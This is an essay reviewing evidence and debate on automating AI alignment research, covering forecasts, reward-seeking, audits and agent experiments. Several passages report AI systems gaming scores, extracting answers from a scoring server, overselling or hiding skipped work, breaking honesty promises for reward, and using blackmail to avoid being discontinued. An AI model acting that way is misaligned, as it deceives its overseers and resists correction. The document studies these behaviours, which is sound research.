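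Spending on AI has also grown quickly at OpenAI, where Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that they found the agents worth using, but not how much faster the research went. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and notes that nearly all of it depends on what companies choose to release. METR's visit improved on that, but Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

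### When AI research might be automated

Forecasts differ by more than a decade, partly because people are forecasting different things. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features two of the forecasters, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | April | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
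| Greenblatt | August | Full automation of AI research | Median about 2031 |
| Patel | 13 November | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | 27 November | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | 27 November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

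In early 2026, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability for 2028, from about 15%, after AI did much better than he expected on large, easily checked software projects. He didn't raise it further because progress on taste was slow and large experiments were expensive. He also expected growth in computing to start slowing within about three years.

Greenblatt made his August forecast before METR's report came out. In April, his best guess was that AI made Anthropic's labour about 1.55 times faster. He wrote that if he came to believe the speed-up was fourfold, he would cut his median estimate of the time until "AI R&D parity" from five years to about two and a half. Parity is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. METR's central estimate implies a roughly fourfold speed-up, so Greenblatt's August median may be out of date.

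Earlier in the year, Patel said he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. He changed his mind mainly because AI improved so fast at mathematics, and because he thinks AI research rewards the same persistence and wide knowledge that mathematics does. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed more. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because coding agents were improving faster than expected. In August, he gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November 10, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down, because METR's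 report put the acceleration about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That is a large change to base on a result with so much redacted evidence, although the redacted evidence may well be stronger than what METR could publish.

Extending Anthropic's own figures gives a similar date. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The weakness of this method is that AI probably took over the easiest tasks first. The share of work done by AI could rise quickly to 80% or 90% and then slow down, with decisions about large experiments among the last to be automated. By Amdahl's law, the remaining tasks would limit how much the research speeds up overall.

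Erdil mainly doubts the feedback loop. An intelligence explosion without much more hardware would require better AI to keep finding ways to get more out of roughly the same computing power and data, over many rounds of improvement. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of this, while Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate a lot once AI does all the research. METR's result doesn't settle this disagreement, because it measures one acceleration while people were still involved and computing power was still growing. A better test would be whether progress keeps accelerating at a company whose computing power isn't growing.

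## Why feedback on values is scarcer than feedback on capability

A company can use a model's loss, benchmark scores or sales to tell whether it has become more capable. It has no comparable measure of whether the model pursues the goals the company intended. Mistakes about facts also lead to visible failures. A trading system that wrongly expects the price of copper to rise will lose money, and a robot with a bad plan for stacking boxes will drop them. But a system can understand the world very well and still have the wrong goal, and if that goal produces high scores, nothing in training will correct it.

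The arithmetic of reinforcement learning shows why. Suppose half of a model's attempts start from what the user needs and the other half from what the grader is likely to reward, and both halves earn the same scores. An attempt's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the rest of the group, so both kinds of reasoning have an average advantage of zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for what happens next. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has an average advantage of Ā, one batch of training changes the logarithm of its weight in the model by

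κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. When Ā is zero, the formula predicts that the behaviour will become neither more nor less common, however long training lasts.

### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described where this might lead in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the essay, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and the things they want but can't measure lose out. He doubts that failure will come from a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

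For example, a hospital can shorten its waiting list by treating more patients or by making it harder to join. Managers might do a little of each. A powerful AI system rewarded only for shortening the list would do whichever was easier, and the figures would look good either way.

In the comments under the essay, Christiano suggests that developers could probably prevent the most obvious disasters by training an AI to take only actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Such a system would not kill people. But he thinks the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because people could not understand the facts that would reveal the problem.

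Carl Shulman replied that such a world would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as websites that maximise clicks. This is a reasonable hope, but it requires people to notice that something is wrong and to recognise a good fix. Christiano thought the typical outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

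### Why skill might outrun good aims

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects some AI system to become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He expects that the good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not carry over to these new situations. He calls this scenario the "sharp left turn".

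According to this argument, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately because those lessons have a simple logical structure, much as the same rules of arithmetic apply to apples and to money. Different systems should therefore end up with similar skills. But those skills are useful for almost any goal, and no similar structure leads an AI to adopt the goals its developers prefer. Greater skill may even undo earlier training. For example, an AI that has learned to accept being switched off may later work out that it would achieve more of its goals by staying on.

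Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and a desire for sex, which used to help them do so. People eventually became clever enough to understand evolution, but they didn't adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that humanity's sudden leap happened for reasons specific to evolution, so it is a poor guide to AI training. Soares anticipates one version of this argument, that culture caused the leap and AI would have no comparable advantage over people who already have culture, but he does not argue the point at length. A commenter on his essay separately suggests that even if scientific skill and stubborn pursuit of a goal have the same underlying structure, an AI might become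 superb at science long before it became stubborn. The commenter compares this to mass and energy, which are equivalent, though people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy did not gain the ability to create vast amounts of matter.

Soares's prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects models to improve on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, and thinks this will give developers false confidence. The good behaviour of current models is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Soares admits that this is inconvenient, and says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change this. However, researchers can already test the narrower claim that training a model to be more capable makes it less faithful to its developers' wishes.

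### Tests too dangerous to run

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* offers a narrower version of the asymmetry that doesn't depend on a theory of how goals form. The most direct way to test an AI system is to let it do the job and observe the results. A developer can test a trading system this way by gradually risking more money, but can't do the same with a superintelligence, because if it were misaligned, the resulting catastrophe would leave no chance to adjust the training.

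Suppose a trading system fails one test in five, and each failure costs $1 million. Twenty tests would cost about $4 million and give the developer about four failures to learn from. If each failure were irreversible, the developer would have only about a 1% chance of getting through all twenty tests, and would then have no failures to learn from.

Research on capabilities is closer to the trading system. A research idea is hard to judge at first, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback isn't itself dangerous, since automated capabilities research could still produce a misaligned AI. For alignment, the safe substitutes are suspect. A developer could reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but research can look good without being correct.

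Scarce feedback alone would not create this gap. Griffin thinks that rare rewards hold back both kinds of research about equally, so the difference is that testing alignment directly is dangerous. Alignment research also has to produce methods that work at each level of capability before AI reaches that level, though it doesn't have to match every capabilities discovery. If it can't produce those methods in time, alignment could fail even if the problem was solvable in principle.

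### Whether values are easier to learn

Beren Millidge draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Soares. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) starts from a passing remark in a paper on training with human feedback that the model judging answers usually generalises better than the model writing them. If this holds widely, an AI's sense of what people value should keep up as its other abilities grow.

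Millidge gives several reasons to expect values to be easier for an AI to learn than capabilities. Reward models are often a small component on top of a much larger language model, and they work well without much training. Pretraining data is full of people discussing their values, so models learn about them with almost no extra effort. Uncertainty about values is also easier to handle, because an AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can usually do fine by assuming it is bad, while one that is unsure how to achieve something has to explore in just the right way.

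Millidge also thinks judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one. Far more people criticise how things turn out than manage to change them, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

Millidge argues persuasively that pretrained language models can already tell ethical from unethical conduct about as well as people can. But Soares expected models to do well on moral questions and takes little comfort in it, because knowing what people value is different from caring about it. The example of children has the same weakness, since a child knows what it wants, whereas an aligned AI has to want what somebody else wants. Judging work is also not always easier than producing it. Physicists in 1880, for example, would have misjudged papers on the aether because most of them believed it existed.

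Millidge accepts some of this, writing that researchers still don't fully understand how training gives an AI its values and that developers also have to choose which values to instil. Millidge also warns that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find the reward model's errors. Researchers have measured this over-optimisation in model judges.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, partly reconciles the two positions by pointing out that they assume different amounts of supervision. While people supervise an AI closely, a good model of human values can help them correct it. Once the AI acts mostly on its own, its behaviour depends on what it is motivated to do. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

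### What audits found in 2025

Jan Leike gives a more practical reply, that developers have already built a form of feedback on values and that models improved when developers used it. The method is automated auditing, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best overall measure of alignment available. An AI agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an AI that will be shut down unless it harms people. The agent tries to provoke the model under test into behaving badly, and a separate model judges the transcript.

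Leike had been worried in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 frequently lied, and most of the early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning would resort to blackmail to avoid being discontinued. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, did much better in audits than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did even better in November. Models from OpenAI and Google improved over roughly the same period, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

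Simple changes produced some of the largest gains. To stop models from turning against their users or developers while working as agents, Anthropic added some examples of good behaviour, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for its reward models. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost zero in its tests. Leike notes that because a model's behaviour is easy to change, someone could also make a malicious version of Claude fairly easily.

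The gains may have come from models learning to recognise tests and behave well during them. Anthropic estimated this effect using methods that look inside the model, and concluded that it was fairly small. It also found and removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware and better behaved, which is the opposite of what one would expect if awareness had caused most of the improvement.

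Still, the quality of an audit depends on the auditor. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes earlier findings that automated auditors often set up unrealistic scenarios and largely fail against models trained to resist them. Rosu and Wang tried to train a better auditor from Claude Haiku 4.5. When they rewarded it for alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them. When they rewarded it for identifying a hidden behaviour they had planted in the audited model's instructions, it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

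They did better by having a judge compare two audits of the same model, and by mixing in models with no planted behaviour. The auditor scored 72.7 for quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and very rarely accused a harmless model. But the method is limited, because planting a behaviour gives the audit an answer key, and nobody has one for the faults that ordinary training introduces by accident. In the April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, AI systems oversold their work mainly on larger and harder tasks, which suggests that some of these faults remain where checking is difficult.

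### What checkable rewards teach

Some of the most direct evidence on whether capability training changes a model's aims comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The paper studies reward-seeking, defined as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Researchers can't measure this by watching ordinary behaviour, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

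Their solution is to change what the model believes. They write thousands of fictional memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers prefer the opposite. They then train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. For a feature such as writing a list in a single line of code, the measure is

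gap = rate when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers avoid stating the preferences in the prompt because the model might not believe them or might suspect a test. That worry was justified in one example, where a model recognised the set-up and sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

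Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party. They then applied it to versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' behaviour changed much less over the run.

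Another test asked whether a model would break an explicit promise of honesty in order to finish a task:

| Version of o3 | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing raised the odds of a broken promise roughly twofold in the earlier version and almost 70-fold in the later one. The later version's low rate of 9% is therefore not very reassuring, since its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

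These versions of o3 were unfinished, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often released models behave like this. Training on checkable rewards may not always have this effect, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran a similar experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after such training, and didn't find the effect. However, this was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3.

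Theory gives some reason to expect reward-seeking to grow. The simplest mechanism is correlation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates training in which the reward depends only on an action's quality, and some actions also have a trait that the reward ignores. The trait spreads when it tends to accompany good actions and declines when it tends to accompany bad ones, so a developer can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly.

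*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework for quantifying the training pressures that make some traits more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that the variety of training environments also matters. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there could be rewarded up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick could be rewarded at most ten times, but working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts.

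In that essay's toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be to make it dominant, and the relation is roughly a power law. The same reasoning supports the hope that varied training builds useful general skills such as planning. But when both earn the same reward, developers can't easily get the skills without the reward-seeking.

Punishing bad behaviour can make it harder to detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that when developers penalise the cheating a monitor catches, a model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore fail to catch cheating later.

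Hu and colleagues try an alternative to penalties. When a monitor catches a model cheating, they confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed, though they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

Reward-seeking also makes good audit results harder to interpret, because audits are graded too. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that does whatever it thinks graders reward could score very well, then behave differently when nobody is grading or when the grader is easy to fool. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 became better behaved as it became less aware of tests, which is some evidence against reward-seeking as the explanation for the company's 2025 gains. The finding doesn't rule out that explanation for other companies' models, and Leike makes no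 claim about those.

### What changes when people can no longer follow the work

Badly chosen measures and reward-seeking are problems in today's models, and researchers can study them because people still understand most of what these models do. Højmark and colleagues could read the promise o3 made and check whether the model had kept it. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". Once models take actions that people can't understand, he expects alignment work to feel like trying to raise the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Christiano's acceptable-looking videos and the sharp left turn both belong to that later period.

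Developers also have not yet faced the test that is too dangerous to run, since they have survived every failure so far and learned from many. Griffin is most unsure how far those lessons will apply to AI much more capable than people. If progress is gradual, developers can try each method on a model only slightly weaker than the next one. A commenter on Griffin's note thinks gradual progress is likely, because AI progress has been fast but continuous and companies now release models more often, with smaller gaps between them. If capability jumps suddenly, as Soares expects, there may be no model close enough to practise on.

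Leike hopes to avoid the dangerous test by having people build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to continue the work, instead of aligning a superintelligence themselves. They can read what the model produces because it is in their own field, so they can test it safely, provided they can tell good alignment research from bad. Another commenter on Griffin's note suggests dividing up the checking, with a leading mathematician approving the mathematics and engineers approving the design, but wouldn't stake the world on it.

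## Which parts of alignment research AI can already do

Leike's plan needs AI that does alignment research about as well as people do, and current AI is much better at some parts of that research than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three grades by how people can evaluate it:

| Grade | How people evaluate it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
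| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improved | Reducing how often a model flatters users or games its tests |
| Normal science | They interpret experiments and test predictions | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere, or whether audits can uncover a hidden goal |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Defining "agency", working out how AI could cause a catastrophe, writing an overall safety plan |

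The grade depends on which checks are available, not on how hard the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. A topic's grade can also change. For example, researchers discussed deceptive AI in theory before models were capable enough for experiments on it. *Takes on Automating Alignment* urges researchers to bring about such changes by turning alignment tasks into ones with a score that an agent can raise.

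Somebody still has to design the score. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classifies this as conceptual work, even though experimenters usually do it and often find it the hardest part of their job.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. People have a good record of evaluating science, and experiments on AI run at computer speed, let researchers inspect the model's internals, and often need less compute than capabilities research. Automated experimenters could then test ways of evaluating conceptual research. Carlsmith thinks developers can probably build an AI as good as top human alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but isn't sure.

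*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on how easily AI could speed them up. For quality of feedback, the safety areas average 3.4 and the capabilities areas 7.5, with alignment theory lowest at 1.4. The overall averages are closer, at 5.2 and 6.5, partly because safety research needs less computing power. These figures average one person's impressions with ratings from three chatbots. A commenter points out that as AI improves, capabilities researchers will need tests lasting weeks or months, while a lot of alignment research can still use short ones, which would narrow the gap.

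### An alignment problem with a score

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that knows more than they do. The strong model might copy its teacher's mistakes, or it might treat the teacher's answers as hints and do better. Researchers measure this with

performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

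Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the result is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. The result is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Its teacher had half a billion parameters. Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. The agents could also send predictions to a server that returned a score, but they had no access to the correct answers.

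Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. In the example above, a score of 0.23 would raise the student's accuracy from 60% to 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would raise it to 79.4%.

The agents tried a wide range of methods. One that scored 0.75 kept only half of the training examples, mostly those where the teacher's label matched how the strong model internally groups similar examples. Wen and colleagues could still understand the methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have taken.

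People also helped at the start by giving each agent a different but vague direction, such as using tools for examining the model's internals. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. But agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed, more detailed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a quick test of an idea before committing to it.

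Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that generating many ideas might make up for poor research taste. This worked on the problem in the paper, but only because a server could score every attempt.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On coding questions, where the strong model had to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the programs. Others trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one with the highest score.

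Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time. If the score went up, the new answer was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But even an honest agent partly fits its method to the test if it submits hundreds of times and keeps what scores best, so the 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data.

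Wen and colleagues checked this by applying two of the best methods to mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. One scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the best human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They made only one attempt, with a simple way of scoring, and they suspect the weak result was due more to their set-up than to the method. Still, an agent that searches for whatever works on two small models will often find something that works only on those two.

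### From a scored problem to an unscored one

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has an objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Progress on it could also help with those other problems. For example, if experts can judge research proposals only a little better than chance, a good weak-to-strong method might use their verdicts to train a model that judges better than they do. That model could then grade the work of automated researchers.

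The ceiling in the formula comes from training on correct answers. Nobody has those for research proposals, so nobody could calculate how much of the gap the method had recovered. Developers would have to trust that a method that works on chat replies also works on proposals. That is risky, because the method that succeeded on mathematics failed on code.

### Ten known failures

A second experiment, in August, was closer to the everyday work of making a model behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each idea, an agent wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks.

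Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those shares as the method's score. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If it closed 90% on one and nothing on the other, it would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model less capable.

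Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't see their results and try again, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. Comparing the agents with the average human idea also exaggerates their lead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human idea closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

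A fairer test compares agents with and without human ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. So once people have chosen the benchmarks, agents seem to need little human taste to find a good method. They still relied on human research, because every run began with a survey of the published literature.

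Agents may also be able to align models stronger than themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is much more encouraging than the earlier attempt with Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for its score on the same audit that produced the 65% figure, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

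A monitor that read the agents' work and reasoning found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a lower rate than readers might expect from the April results. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

People had already done the conceptual part by deciding which faults mattered and how to measure them. That choice affected the results, since methods developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise. New or very rare faults may have no benchmark. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so a team that can now test hundreds of ideas could test only a few. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

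### Research projects without a single score

Many safety projects fall into Carlsmith's middle grade, where someone has to interpret an experiment's results. Ryan Greenblatt tried to automate several small ones, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and described the results in an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research. The agents could complete fairly straightforward tasks that would take a person a day to a few weeks.

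The biggest obstacle was poor judgment. Agents made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. Greenblatt often compensated by making them do the project much more thoroughly, which meant a lot of extra low-value work. Greenblatt expected that agents would soon be able to do many weeks of mostly well-specified safety research.

Greenblatt's other April essay for Redwood Research describes how overselling affects this kind of work. On one task, Opus 4.5 had to reproduce a published experiment and test variations. It often skipped large parts without saying so in its report. When Greenblatt asked such agents directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually said they hadn't.

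In another case, an AI wrote a set of questions that were meant to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions already contained the answer to one of the steps. The AI didn't mention this flaw when asked to show some of the data, and presented a neat sample instead, but it named the problem immediately when asked if there were any issues. A third AI had to combine several solutions to an optimisation problem, one of which had got its high score through blatant cheating. The AI knew this but didn't point it out, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning the combination.

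Greenblatt thinks that graders in training most likely rewarded work that looked complete, so models learned to skip the parts where failure would be obvious. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging the research. On conceptual and writing tasks, they hardly seemed to try. Companies have a strong incentive to fix problems customers notice, but Greenblatt doubts this will be enough for problems that are hard to measure. He therefore expects safety research to suffer more than capabilities research.

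The models Greenblatt used are now several releases old. Greenblatt also ran them for long periods without supervision and near the limit of their abilities, where such behaviour is most common. But a researcher who plans to hand over whole projects will use AI in much the same way.

### Whether judgment is a small part of the job

Leike thinks automated alignment research can succeed even if AI judgment stays weak. *Alignment is not solved* estimates that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of the time people spend on alignment research. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code for Anthropic's alignment work, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and doing most of the transcript reading. Models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

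In an informal poll in late 2025, managers on the team said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies they thought the tools raised output per person by at least 11% to 33%, which is useful but far from automation.

Leike suggests several ways to address models' weak research judgment. Developers could train models on examples of good research taste. They could also let models try many ideas, including ones a better researcher would reject, then filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

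Agents that can easily run many experiments can find good ideas without research taste, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. Every good idea passes the test, and so do 5% of the bad ones by chance. That leaves 10 good ideas and about 50 bad ones, so only 17% of the apparent successes are real. Repeating each successful experiment once raises the share to 80%, and repeating it again raises it to 99%.

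But this works only if the bad ideas pass by luck. If they pass because the test measures the wrong thing, they will pass every time, and the share of real successes will stay at 17%. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, as a commenter on Leike's essay warns. And if the filter relies on the agents' own reports, agents can push bad results to the top by overselling them.

Leike's estimate of how people spend their time is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the time a task takes doesn't show how important it is. A team might choose a question in an afternoon and take six months to answer it, but a poor choice would waste the six months. As experiments get faster, choosing questions takes up a larger share of the total time.

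Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main constraint is turning vague concerns into precise questions, which is nearly the opposite of Leike's view. For example, many researchers are concerned about "deceptive alignment", in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. To test for it, someone has to define it precisely and be confident that the test measures the right thing. An AI can propose many definitions, but a person still has to recognise which one captures the original concern.

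In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at turning concerns into precise questions, with no dramatic change for 18 months, and thought choosing research directions would probably be the last part AI took over. The evidence for this is limited. People working on three of the five research agendas at Africa's organisation reported that they hadn't found the right precise questions, but Africa knew of no good benchmark for the skill.

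*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, later experiment at Meta, in which an agent was asked to create a benchmark for AI research agents and revise it over ten rounds. The benchmark was meant to be hard, so the agent aimed for low scores from other models, while a separate judge checked that the tasks were valid and solvable. When the agent made every choice itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which left almost no room to measure improvement.

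Human direction, especially detailed direction, helped the agent build benchmarks. One benchmark tested whether a model could tell if an author's reply to a reviewer really answered the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from a one-sentence instruction and 65.9 on the version it built from a detailed plan and a list of sources. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the corresponding scores were 90.7 and 84.4.

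The agent worked without direction only once, so the 98 could partly be bad luck. The detailed plans always came with sources, so either the plans or the sources could have caused the improvement. Li and colleagues also expect agents to get better at this. But the result fits the two Anthropic experiments, in which agents did very well at raising scores that people had designed. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Leike's workarounds therefore look strong for problems that already have a good measure, while Africa's constraint applies to problems that don't.

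A bad measure of alignment also does more harm when more capable agents optimise for it. Cotton-Barratt warns that developers may be better at designing training that aligns AI than at measuring whether the training worked. If so, telling agents to optimise for the best available measure could produce a less aligned AI than training it by the developers' own best guess.

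## Whether errors in automated alignment research would be noticed

When progress on an alignment problem can't be measured well, people have to read the AI agents' research and judge whether it is right. Plans to automate alignment research usually assume that judging research is easier than doing it.

### Is checking easier than doing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike states this assumption as a general principle, that evaluation is easier than generation, and applies it to alignment research. Leike's 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives everyday examples. A spectator can see who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and a shopper can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. Programmers overlook many bugs in a large codebase, but they can quickly confirm a bug if somebody names the faulty line and an input that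 makes it fail.

Leike accepts that there are exceptions, mainly in cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he doubts research is one of them. If alignment ideas were as hard to evaluate as to invent, anyone who had a good one would struggle to convince colleagues, and each researcher would have to discover it separately.

This argument shows that researchers can recognise a good idea when somebody explains it, but not that they will reject a bad one. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had no trouble communicating the idea of the aether to one another, even though the aether doesn't exist.

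The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks it is wrong that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He says the principle seems obvious to people who have studied problems like sudoku because the solutions to those problems are easy to check by definition. As a counterexample, he notes that it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

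The usual reply is that a customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large primes instantly, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If whoever multiplied the primes also shares them, checking is easy.

Checking therefore depends on the maker's cooperation, and Wentworth worries mainly about makers who don't cooperate. Someone who wants to leave a security hole in a program only has to hide it in one place, but the reviewer has to search the whole program. Critics respond that the reviewer can have another AI system search for holes, and that a hole is easy to confirm once it has been found. This works well for the flaws that the second system finds, but the reviewer also has to know when to stop looking, and a report that no flaws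 remain is much harder to confirm.

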